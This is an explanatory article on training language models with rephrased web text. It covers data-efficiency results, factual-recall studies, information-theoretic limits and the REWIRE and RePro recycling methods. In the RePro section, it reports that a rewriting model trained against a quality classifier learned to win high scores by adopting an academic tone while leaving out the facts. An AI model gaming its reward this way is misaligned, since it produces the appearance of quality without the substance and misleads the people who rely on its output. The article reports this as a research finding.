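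With well-tuned repetition of the real pages alone, the 300-million-parameter model reached an in-distribution loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each page lowered it to 3.41. The loss fell with each increase in the number of rewrites, but had nearly leveled off by 32. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by 5%. So what the model learned from encyclopedic prose carried over to ordinary web pages.

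The data efficiency of 1.48 comes from the earlier study's curve for the ordinary recipe, L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, where L is the loss and D is billions of tokens. Solving for D gives about 345 million tokens at a loss of 3.55 and about 507 million at 3.41, a ratio of 1.47, which matches the published figure up to rounding. Regularisation therefore makes the baseline equivalent to about 345 million tokens of ordinary training instead of 200 million, and the 1.48 measures the further gain from the rewrites.

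To get a steady improvement, the researchers kept two separate streams of text. One contains only the real pages, and the other contains all the rewrites shuffled together with one copy of each real page. Each training sequence comes from one of the two streams. The researchers tune the proportion drawn from each stream and, separately, how often the model goes through the real stream. In a single shuffled pile, the number of rewrites would determine both. With 32 rewrites per page, real text would make up only about 5% of the pile, and the model would drift towards the generator's style. Repeating the pile to give the real pages more weight would also repeat all the rewrites.

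With separate real and synthetic streams, extra rewrites should never hurt, because the researchers can keep every other setting and repeat the rewrites less. The best share for the synthetic stream was 75% regardless of the number of rewrites. The best number of passes over the real stream rose from 4 with two rewrites per page to 16 with 32, while the best weight decay fell from 0.8 to 0.4, so the rewrites evidently provided some regularisation. With 32 rewrites per page, the whole run was about 12.8 billion tokens, so each real page appeared 18 or 19 times and each rewrite two or three times.

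In a smaller experiment with two rewrites per page, leaving out the real stream raised the loss from 3.456 to 3.521, which removed about 70% of the gain.

### Joining the rewrites into one long text

Shuffling scatters the versions of a page across the training run. Kim and colleagues also tried "stitching" all the rewrites of a page together into a "megadocument", with the original at the end. A megadocument with 32 rewrites is about 24,000 tokens long, roughly six times the model's context window. Stitching raised the data efficiency from 1.48 to 1.64 without any additional generated text.

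When versions of a page are placed one after another, the model can use the earlier ones to predict the later ones, which gives it practice in carrying information across long stretches of text. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. The researchers suspect this is because a rewrite usually has less detail than its source, so reconstructing the full page from shorter versions is harder than shortening it. They think a model learns more from the harder task.

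Stitching's advantage grows mostly because the model can train for longer. With 32 stitched rewrites, it could go through the real pages 32 times instead of 16 before it overfitted, and the best share for the synthetic stream rose to 90%. These settings mean about five times as many training steps. When the researchers trained on megadocuments with the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, stitching still helped, but the gain no longer grew with the number of rewrites. The 32 passes and the 90% share were the highest values they tried, so the best values may be higher.

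Another kind of megadocument is made by adding text to the page itself. The researchers cut the page into 33 equal pieces. At each of the 32 cuts, the generator reads everything before and after it and writes a rationale, a short passage giving the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one part to the next. In the invented notice about the footbridge at Tolley Mill, a rationale before "12 people max" might explain that councils set such limits after an engineer has assessed the load. The researchers insert the rationales, which average 424 tokens, at the cuts.

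This method reached a data efficiency of 1.80 with about 2.2 billion generated tokens instead of 3.7 billion. At 32 generations per page, its loss was 0.07 lower than that of shuffled rewrites, and its average accuracy on the three tests was 9% above the baseline, compared with 6% for stitching. It allowed the same longer training as stitching. It brings in the most outside knowledge because the generator is prompted to add background missing from the page. An earlier test of the same idea on mathematical web pages did not improve loss.

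Megadocuments helped on short pages as well as long ones. The largest gain was on code. At 32 generations, the better method's loss on Python files was 0.24 lower than the loss with shuffled rewrites.

The two Stanford studies used nearly the same set-up, so rephrasing can be compared with the best ways of training on repeated pages. The last column gives data efficiency relative to one 300-million-parameter model trained on repeated pages with tuned regularisation. The values in the last two rows come from applying the same curve to the published losses.

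| Training on 200 million real tokens | In-distribution loss | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated pages, one model | 3.55 to 3.57 | 1 |
| With 32 shuffled rewrites per page | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| With 32 stitched rewrites per page | about 3.37 | 1.64 |
| With 32 rationales per page | about 3.34 | 1.80 |
| Repeated pages, one model distilled from an ensemble of eight | 3.36 | about 1.8 |
| Repeated pages, ensemble of eight | 3.32 | about 2.0 |

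The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies sampled slightly different pages and treated the boundaries between documents differently. But the distilled model is the same size as the models trained on rewrites, and it did better than training on 32 shuffled rewrites, without using Llama. With little text but plenty of computation, it makes sense to try ensembling before rewriting text with a generator, or to do both. Kim and colleagues found that the gains from ensembling and rewriting add up. The projected limit for a large ensemble trained only on real pages was 3.31, and every form of rewriting lowered it by at least 0.12. Training the ensemble on the output of another such model left the limit almost unchanged, at 3.32. Rewrites therefore seem to add something beyond the benefit of averaging many models.

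### Factual recall in Kimi K2

The best-known comparison for factual recall, which loss on web pages barely measures, comes from a much larger model. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an open model with about a trillion parameters, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. One pass over knowledge-rich text isn't enough for a model to absorb it, but many passes bring diminishing returns and overfitting, so the developers had a model rephrase part of that text.

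Their pipeline has three features that WRAP lacked or had only in simple form. First, it uses a range of prompts to rewrite the same content in different styles and from different perspectives. Second, it splits long documents into chunks of about 256 tokens and gives the generator the chunks it has already rewritten, so that the finished text is coherent. WRAP rewrote each passage on its own. Third, an automatic check compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source.

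The developers compared rephrasing with repetition on an early checkpoint of K2, meaning a saved copy from partway through training. They trained it further in three ways on encyclopedic text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite of each text | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites of each text | 1 | 28.94% |

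In each case, the model trained on every text ten times in some form. Training on ten different rewrites scored 5.2 points higher than training on the original ten times. Variety across the rewrites can account for at most 1.5 of those points, because repeating a single rewrite ten times (the middle row) already gained 3.6 points and is no more varied than repeating the raw text. The 3.6-point gain could come from clearer prose or from facts that the generator added. The checkpoint may also have trained on the raw articles earlier, so that even a single rewrite was new to it. The report includes no repeat runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

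Kimi Team saw similar gains on other large collections of knowledge text but rephrased each at most twice, compared with ten versions in the experiment and 32 in the Stanford study. The team adds that keeping facts accurate across varied sources and avoiding made-up content remain open problems at this scale.

Another result suggests that the same recall may take less computation. *KItCAT* (2026) teaches new documents to an already trained model by corrupting random tokens in the context while training it to predict the next token. On a set of documents about companies, this gave 27.6% accuracy on questions about the text, compared with 27.4% for training on ten rewrites of each document, and took about 15% of the computation. In the WRAP paper, by contrast, swapping or deleting words did much worse than rephrasing. The WRAP runs trained a small model from scratch and measured perplexity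 on many kinds of text, where corrupted input is probably a greater handicap than it is for a model already trained on the language.

### A generator that knows more than the student

Some of the factor of 1.48 may come from outside knowledge that Llama put into the rewrites, and the same concern applies to Kimi K2's rewrites. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up isn't ideal. A generator trained on only 200 million tokens couldn't follow an instruction to rephrase, and training a capable one from scratch was beyond their budget.

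Their main reply is an experiment with a larger student, their term for the model that trains on the rewrites. If rewrites helped only because the student was much weaker than Llama, a stronger student should gain less. They trained students of 1.5 billion parameters, five times as large as before, on the same pages and rewrites. The improvement over real pages alone was larger for all three methods, by at least 0.06 in loss, even though the larger student started from a better baseline.

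That is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but not conclusive. A larger model can also store more of any facts Llama added to the text, so it could gain more from leaked knowledge too. And a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 million real tokens is still far below Llama's level. The researchers tuned the larger students less thoroughly and argue that the true gap is probably wider. That follows only if the real-data baseline was close to its best, since a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the gain.

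In one cited experiment, Llama improved by training on its own rewrites, and in several cited studies a larger generator brought no further benefit. The lack of benefit from larger generators fits the view that rephrasing is a fairly simple skill, more like blurring or cropping a photograph to get extra training images than like teaching. This finding is harder to reconcile with the rationales, whose prompt explicitly calls for outside knowledge.

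Roberts and colleagues' rewrites helped even though the generator and student had trained on the same real text, so leaked knowledge can't be the whole explanation. But their corpus was 25 times as large as the one in the Stanford study. Nobody has yet measured how much of the 1.48 would remain if the generator had been trained on only the student's 200 million tokens.

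## Why rewording adds something when it adds no facts

Models have gained a great deal from rephrased text in experiments where the generator had no outside knowledge to add, so rephrasing seems to be more than a slow way to copy one model into another. These gains need explaining because a faithful rewrite contains no facts that its source page lacked, which is a theoretical reason to suspect that the whole benefit comes from the generator's outside knowledge.

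### What information theory rules out

The objection uses mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the state of the world, D the collected web pages and R the rewrites. If the generator's only source of knowledge is D, the data processing inequality says that

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;D)

Rewrites can't contain more information about the world than the original pages, no matter how many there are. Random sampling doesn't change this, because random numbers contain no such information.

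Real generators have trained on other text. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add a term for any outside signal that enters the process, such as a fixed teacher model. With G for the generator, the bound becomes

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;G | D)

where the last term is what the generator knows about the world beyond what the pages contain. A rewrite of the notice about the footbridge at Tolley Mill could give the length of the bridge only if the generator happened to know it. A generator that makes up a length adds words but no information.

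A model trained only on its own output can at best keep what it knows. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues saw no improvement from the simplest method of repeatedly training OLMo-2 models on their own text. Rephrasing is different because the generator reads a source page each time, so a model trained on the rephrased text can know at most what the generator and the pages contain together.

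The bound is also only an upper limit, and a model with limited parameters and training time may fall far below it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. Given unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key could recover a message from its encrypted form, so the two are equally informative by Shannon's measure. But a human reader can't use the information in the encrypted version until it is decrypted.

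*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that computation sometimes creates something to learn. The researchers trained language models to predict the result of running a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that all change at each step by one fixed rule, for 48 steps. They tested three equally short rules. The models learned the first almost at once and made no progress on the second, whose results looked random. On the third, the loss kept falling as training went on, so there was a lot of structure to learn. The researchers advise against synthetic data made by transformations that are easy to undo. The inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from rewriting, but experiments are needed to tell whether paraphrasing actually helps.

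### One wording or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people so that a model could have no outside knowledge of them. Each had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person by filling in templates, with about 50 templates for each attribute. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on only these biographies, for hundreds of passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

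The model memorised the biographies almost perfectly, and also the answers it saw in fine-tuning. But when each person had only one biography, it answered just 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. A model of 682 million parameters that read the biographies 1,350 times did no better. More versions of the same six facts raised the score:

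| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| One biography, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, standard order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The five biographies of each person contained no more information than one would, so the whole gain came from making that information easier to learn. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, so Allen-Zhu and Li suggest prompting generators to do this. WRAP rewrites a page passage by passage, which keeps its overall order, so it may have missed part of this benefit.

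### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why the versions mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier to its internal state at several points in a biography. If the classifier could identify the employer from the state right after the person's name, the model must have linked the employer to the name.

With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from the combination of everything that came before it, such as the person's birth date, birth city and university. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier identified all six attributes nearly 100% of the time before the text had mentioned any of them.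 Results from a second test, which showed the model only the person's name, closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions.

Rewording likely helps because it can change the order of the details about a person. In a fixed order, the earlier details identify the person just as well as the name does. When the order varies, the name is the only cue that always comes first.

Rewording can help even when only some people have several biographies. The researchers added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Reading several versions of some people's biographies apparently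 taught the model to attach facts to names in general. The extra text had to be similar to the original biographies. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still couldn't answer the questions.

Putting questions into pre-training also helped. A model trained on one biography per person, plus questions about half the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Question-and-answer rewrites may therefore teach a model to store facts so that it can retrieve them when asked, as well as making it familiar with the test format. In that experiment, though, questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pre-training.

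The biographies are much more uniform than the web, where many pages already describe a well-known person in different words. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) relies on Allen-Zhu and Li's finding but uses 200 to 300 short texts per invented entity in each language, to imitate how facts are scattered across real pages. Rewriting should matter most for facts that appear on only a page or two, and Allen-Zhu and Li recommend it particularly for rare but important material.

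### A model that learns from its own rewrites

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, tested a full-sized model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on QuALITY, a reading test based on 265 real articles and short books that total 1.3 million tokens. The model rewrote the articles hundreds of times, trained on its rewrites, and then answered multiple-choice questions without access to the articles.

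Training a model on 840 million tokens of rewritten articles raised its accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, while repeating the original articles for up to the same number of tokens raised it by at most 3.5 points. The same model had written the rewrites, so they couldn't give it knowledge it lacked, apart from what was in the articles. Accuracy was still rising after hundreds of rewrites of each article, by a roughly constant amount each time the amount of text doubled.

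The method worked much less well on anatomy. Kotha and colleagues had the model rewrite textbooks, including *Gray's Anatomy*, and tested it on MMLU's anatomy questions. Training on the rewrites raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points and training on the original books by at most 1.5, while looking up relevant passages at test time raised it by 12.6. The books therefore contained useful information that the model did not learn even from many rewritten versions. The researchers suspect the fit between questions and text matters, because the QuALITY questions were written about those articles and the anatomy questions were not written about the textbooks.

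Weak generators can fail at rewording. Kim and colleagues describe early runs of the same experiment in which rewrites by Llama 1B Instruct gave no meaningful gain and could do harm in larger amounts. A generator that misreads an article probably spreads its mistakes through hundreds of versions. Kotha and colleagues also found that their 8-billion-parameter model made more factual errors when its sampling was more random, so they reduced the randomness. In the FinePhrase experiments a 1-billion-parameter generator was good enough, but those tests measured general ability, not recall of particular documents.

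Beyond 8 billion parameters, a larger generator added little. For the 8-billion-parameter student, moving from a 3-billion to an 8-billion-parameter generator added 3.8 points, and moving on to 70 billion added 1.2. Training the generator on the articles before it rewrote them made no difference. Larger students gained more than smaller ones from the same rewrites.

### When paraphrasing runs out

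Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had used the same articles and reached a less favourable conclusion about rephrasing. They rewrote the articles repeatedly with three prompts, for easy, medium and hard prose, and trained Llama 3 8B on the rewrites. Accuracy rose so slowly that they stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the articles. They blamed a lack of variety, since paraphrasing a textbook only repeats its content, while lecture notes and forum discussions apply and connect its ideas.

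EntiGraph, an alternative to paraphrasing, first has a generator list the important people, places and concepts in an article. It then picks pairs and triplets from the list and asks the generator how they are related in that article. For the Tolley Mill notice, a prompt about "the flood" and "the twelve-person limit" might produce a passage tracing the flood, the closure, the new decking and the new limit. The notice never directly connects the flood to the limit. The passage might also present the limit as a result of the flood, which the notice doesn't claim, so EntiGraph is more likely than paraphrasing to introduce unsupported claims.

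GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens in this way. Training on them raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieving the relevant passages at test time, without this training, raised it to 60.4%, so the training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval. Training on the raw articles instead lowered its accuracy slightly.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a toy model in which a document states some relations between pairs of entities and the student memorises only what its training text states. If the document links A to B and B to C, the generator can write out the link from A to C. With 1,000 entities and an average of two stated links from each, the document states 0.2% of all possible links, but by their formula about 63% follow from it. EntiGraph therefore "rearranges" knowledge without creating any, as the data processing inequality requires. The generator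 cannot derive the other 37%, however much text it writes. The toy model assumes that every chain of links gives a true and useful fact, which may not hold for real articles.

The two studies of QuALITY appear to conflict on whether paraphrasing keeps working, but their methods differed. Kotha and colleagues generated 22 times as much text and used all four of their prompts, including a question-and-answer prompt that Yang and colleagues had left out of their rephrasing baseline because it was tailored to the task.

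Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, suggest that the fourth prompt matters a lot. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure factual questions, with about 4 billion generated words for each method:

| Training text | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
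| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3–66.3% |

In Active Reading, the generator first proposes ways to study a particular article, such as building a timeline or relating a new fact to known ones, then writes text for each. The higher-scoring version told the generator what kind of test to expect. Scores from paraphrasing stopped improving early, probably because there are only so many ways to paraphrase one article. Scores from questions also levelled off, but at a higher level.

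Both studies therefore support using several kinds of rewriting when a model must learn specific facts from a small set of documents. Entity pairs may not be necessary. Kotha and colleagues gained 16.6 points on QuALITY without GPT-4 or EntiGraph, compared with EntiGraph's 16.7, though they used more text and a slightly different student model.

### Separating wording, cleanliness and outside knowledge

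Rewrites could help by varying the wording of a fact, by being cleaner than the source, or by passing on knowledge from a stronger generator. Most web-scale experiments change all three at once.

The biography experiments isolate the effect of varied wording and order, because the single biographies were already clean and the templates contained no information about the people. The self-improvement result on QuALITY comes close to isolating the same effect in real text, since the articles are edited prose and the student already had the generator's knowledge. EntiGraph does not isolate it, because GPT-4 had more knowledge than the student. Without seeing the articles, GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, against 39.5% for Llama 3 8B.

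A developer can separate the effect of cleaner text from that of rewording by having a model edit pages without rewriting them. In *Programming Every Example* (2024), a small model writes a program for each page that deletes advertisements, stray links and gibberish, and ordinary software runs it. *RefineX* (2025) trains a model to write such programs and compares the edited pages with filtered ones. Because the program works on the existing text, the model has little chance to vary the wording or add facts. The rephrasing studies provide only indirect evidence about cleaning. Pieler and colleagues found that the benefit of rewriting disappeared once the source pages were good enough, which suggests that cleaning mattered for the noisier pages. But cleaning alone can't easily explain why 32 rewrites of each page lowered loss on ordinary, uncleaned web pages in the Stanford experiments.

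Outside knowledge is harder to isolate, because any generator that can rewrite well has been trained on a great deal of text. Roberts and colleagues excluded it by training the generator on the student's own corpus. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford, 2025) did this by pairing similar web pages, training a model to write one page of a pair from the other, and using it to generate new pages. With either 10 or 50 billion real tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the real and generated pages consistently beat one trained on the real pages repeated 20 times. The gain can't come from outside knowledge, since every fact came from the same corpus. But the generator went beyond paraphrase, taking an idea from the source page and writing a different text around it. Twenty repeats may also be too many for the best result, so a baseline with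 fewer repeats might have narrowed the gap.

*BeyondWeb* reports that a generator's general quality didn't predict how useful its rewrites were, and that generators from different families gave largely similar benefits. But a rephrasing prompt gives a generator little opportunity to use its own knowledge, while an open-ended request for questions gives it more. In *RePro*, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote varied questions and answers about good web pages. A student trained on them did well on reading comprehension and world knowledge but worse overall than one trained on faithful rewrites by a much smaller model. The paper attributes much of the gain from the questions to the generator's own knowledge. This is plausible, but the comparison also changed the format of the text, so it can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would use two generators that rewrite equally well, only one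 of which knows the facts being tested.

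## Rewriting the pages that filters throw away

FinePhrase and the Stanford experiments started from pages that had already passed a strict quality filter. Such filters reject most of the web, so rewriting the rejected pages could add far more training text than rewriting the good ones again. In the first large test, REWIRE raised the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.5 points, while doubling the supply of raw pages raised them by only 0.5. A much smaller generator, trained to stay close to its source, later did better in most comparisons. But a program that only deletes noise from pages, and so can't invent anything, raised scores about as much as REWIRE in some of the same tests.

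### What the filters reject

Most of these experiments draw on DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of Common Crawl text that has been filtered with simple rules and deduplicated. A fastText classifier then scores each page by its words and short phrases, and the top tenth becomes DCLM, the strong raw corpus in the FinePhrase comparisons. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Recycling the Web* that some pipelines discard up to 99% of the original crawl.

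Filters throw away some useful pages. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a large open model to judge 5,000 web pages that had also been put through the usual filtering rules. Depending on the rule, the model rated 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping. The rules mostly keep or drop whole pages, so one noisy paragraph can cause a useful article to be dropped.

Loosening the filter alone doesn't help, though. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 28.8 billion tokens on the top tenth of a pool, using each page four times, and it scored 28.9. With the top fifth, using each page twice, it scored 28.2. (These scores are averages over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.) In *RePro*, Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong of Carnegie Mellon University made the same change with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and the score fell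 from 28.6 to 27.1. At these training lengths, repeating good pages worked better than adding worse ones.

Rewriting rejected pages is meant to get around this, and developers already do it. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the technical report on a model that handles images and text, describes turning pages that failed a quality filter into 500 billion tokens of cleaner prose, written in the voices of different roles. That is much less than the 8.4 trillion tokens of filtered text inherited from an earlier project, but more than FinePhrase contains.

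### Guided rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model

In REWIRE, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B first rewrites every page in the pool, good or bad. The expert-planning prompt, which the FinePhrase team also tested, presents the page as a draft by an AI assistant. The improved version should be no shorter than the draft and should use its details "whenever they are useful". A new fastText classifier then ranks the rewrites and keeps the top tenth. The researchers trained it to give high scores to text resembling synthetic instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and low scores to typical rewrites.

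The final mixture contains about as many rewritten tokens as filtered raw ones. Training length stays the same, so adding rewrites halves the number of passes over each raw page.

| Model size | Filtered raw text | Filtered raw text with rewrites | Filtered raw text, pool twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
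| 7 billion, trained twice as long | 45.6 | 47.9 | 47.4 |

Adding the rewrites helped at every size, and by more than doubling the raw pool did. In the longer training run, their lead over the doubled pool shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5, probably because fresh pages become more valuable once the model has read the old ones eight times. The 3-billion result also depended on the proportions. An even mixture gained only 0.2 points, while drawing 60% of the training text from raw pages gained the 1.3 points in the table. Rewrites alone did worse than raw text, at 27.0 against 28.9 for the smallest model and 31.7 against 36.2 for the next, so REWIRE works only as an addition to good pages.

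About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that the ordinary filter would have rejected. Random selection would have given about 90%, because rejected pages make up about nine-tenths of the pool. A rewrite's quality score was only weakly correlated with its source's score (rank correlation 0.18). Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign that REWIRE can turn poor pages into good ones. It could equally mean that the source hardly matters because the generator supplies so much of the text.

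One of their printed samples supports the less flattering reading. The source is machine-made spam, with strings of random names and adverbs around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewrite is a tidy guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into the note-taking program. Llama supplied every instruction and took only the topic from the page, which this report counts as generation from scratch. Another sample, on surgery that avoids blood transfusions, follows its source closely but adds a claim the page doesn't make, that such surgery lowers the risk of complications from transfusion.

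The researchers describe the web page as a first draft whose gaps the generator may fill, and they list invented content as a risk. To check for harm, they tested the trained models on factual questions. Adding rewrites raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 23.4% to 26.6%, and its score on a group of seven knowledge tests from 51.3 to 54.3. The rewrites therefore did not make the model less accurate overall, but a generator that adds its own knowledge to the text would raise these scores too, even if many of its rewrites misrepresented their sources.

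### Training a small generator to stay faithful

*RePro* replaces REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter generator with one of 1 billion (OLMo 2) or 4 billion (Qwen 3) parameters, which needs about a thirtieth or less of the computing time. It trains this generator by reinforcement learning, with the generator writing eight versions of each page. Training scores each version, subtracts the average of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes above-average versions more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

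The score has four parts. Let x be the page and x′ the rewrite:

- Quality: r_quality = Q(x′) − Q(x), where Q is an overall grade of up to 5 from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and focus.
- Meaning: r_meaning = 1 if BERTScore(x, x′) ≥ 0.65, and 0 otherwise. BERTScore measures how closely the tokens of one text match those of another in meaning.
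- Structure: r_structure = 1 if another model judges that the rewrite keeps the page's format, so that a list stays a list and code stays code, and 0 otherwise.
- Length: r_length = 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the page, and 0 otherwise.

The total is

r = 3 · r_quality + r_meaning + r_structure + r_length

Suppose the notice about the footbridge at Tolley Mill has a grade of 2, and a faithful rewrite in the same format gets a 4. The rewrite's total reward is 3 × 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. A plain copy gets 3, since it doesn't improve the grade but passes all three faithfulness checks. A long, invented history of the bridge that also gets a grade of 4 but fails all three checks scores 6, which is more than the copy and as much as a faithful rewrite that improves the grade by one point. The three faithfulness rewards together are worth one point of quality, so they discourage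 invention without ruling it out.

No reward directly penalises a rewrite for being too short. The meaning check catches severe cuts, and the prompt includes instructions to keep everything relevant and add no claims. With the prompt alone, the 4-billion-parameter model's rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.69. Training raised the average to 0.75 and the share of rewrites with the top grade from 25% to 60%.

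A score that is good at choosing among existing pages can be a bad target for a model that writes new ones. When the developers used the DCLM fastText classifier as the quality reward, the generator quickly learned to get high scores by writing in an academic tone. Given a web page listing five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, it wrote that the text "outlines five significant facts", then described the casualty figures without giving any. Another reward, based on how much a page helps a partly trained model, was too hard to optimise, and the generator ended up not rewriting at all.

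### What the faithful rewrites gained

For the main comparison, the *RePro* developers mixed equal amounts of filtered raw text and recycled text, and used DCLM's classifier to select the recycled part as well. They trained models of three sizes and tested them on a set of 22 tests similar to REWIRE's:

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
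| Filtered raw text only | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| With WRAP's Wikipedia-style rewrites | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| With pages cleaned by ProX | 19.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| With REWIRE rewrites | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| With RePro rewrites, 1-billion generator | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| With RePro rewrites, 4-billion generator | 21.7 | 29.9 | 36.3 |

The gains of 3.7% to 14.5% are relative to the raw-text score. With the 1-billion-parameter generator, the absolute gains are 2.8 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 1.3 for the largest. When the developers trained the largest model for 50% longer, its gain grew to 1.7 points. Three repeat runs of the smallest model on raw text differed by about 0.05 points, so chance can't explain its 2.8-point gain. The developers did not repeat the runs for the two larger models.

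RePro's developers also conclude that it at least doubles REWIRE's gains. That holds in this table, but the comparison at 2.8 billion parameters may be unfair to REWIRE. REWIRE gains 0.2 points there, the same as Nguyen and colleagues got at a similar size with an even mixture. When they changed the mixture to 60% raw text, the gain rose to 1.3 points, which matches RePro's, but the RePro experiments always used an even split. The evidence is stronger for the smallest model, because the developers also ran REWIRE's prompt on the same pages with the same 4-billion-parameter base model, and it scored 19.9 against RePro's 21.7.

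RePro's developers claim two to three times the data efficiency, but their result is that adding rewrites made the usable training set two to three times the size of the good raw text, which is not data efficiency as defined earlier. They kept 7.2 billion tokens of filtered raw text and added increasing amounts of rewrites. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did best with 7.2 billion rewritten tokens, about as well with 14.4 billion, and worse with 21.6 billion, when lower-ranked rewrites came in. The closest evidence on data efficiency in the earlier sense is the developers' report that RePro beat filtered raw text from a pool four times as large. But fresh pages add little to these benchmark scores over short runs. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments, doubling the pool gained only 0.5 to 0.7 points.

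The best evidence that recycling itself works comes from a run that used only rewrites of pages the classifier had rejected. That run kept 77% of the gain for the smallest model. In the normal selection, 63.5% of RePro's rewrites came from rejected pages, compared with 31% to 43% for WRAP, ProX and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Without any raw text, rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter generator scored 20.2, slightly better than the filtered pages at 19.0. REWIRE's rewrites alone scored 18.7.

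WRAP's Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score of the smallest model (400 million parameters) by half a point, made almost no difference to the middle one and lowered the score of the largest (2.8 billion parameters) by 1.4 points. The largest model lost 2.9 points on reading comprehension and 2.6 on language understanding, while its scores on commonsense and symbolic problems barely changed. The developers think larger models are hurt more by the rewrites' limited variety and drift from the original web text, but they didn't test this. The rewriting style may matter too, because WRAP's original accuracy gains came from question-and-answer rewrites. The baseline here was also the best tenth of a much cleaner pool, which left less for a paraphrase to improve. Testing only the smallest model would have led the developers to choose data that harmed the largest.

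### Counting the key points

To measure faithfulness, the developers sampled 30,000 pages and checked whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted each key point of the original page. They took the method from Long2RAG, a benchmark that tests how many of the main points in a set of documents a long answer covers. In the Tolley Mill notice, the key points might be the reopening, the closure after the flood, the new decking, the lower limit on people, the ban on bikes and the paid parking behind the chapel. The Wikipedia-style rewrite in the first section supports five of these six points and omits the parking, so it would score 83%.

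RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points, and the share they omitted was up to 92% smaller than for WRAP or REWIRE. If RePro omitted 4%, for example, the worse of the other two methods would have omitted half. REWIRE's prompt tells the generator to remove digressions and use only what helps, so some omission is intended. But losing that much would be serious for a method meant to preserve what the web contains, especially for facts that appear on few other pages.

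The count has two weaknesses. The *RePro* paper prints the prompts for its other model-based checks but not for this one, so it is hard to know what counted as a key point. More importantly, the method checks only what happened to the source's content, not what the rewrite added. In the Gallipoli example, RePro's version keeps the location, the date, the name of the campaign and all five national death tolls. It also says that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the page doesn't mention. REWIRE's version keeps the death tolls too, but adds the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the bombardment of the Ottoman defences and Winston Churchill's resignation. Both could score highly on key points, although REWIRE's version adds much more.

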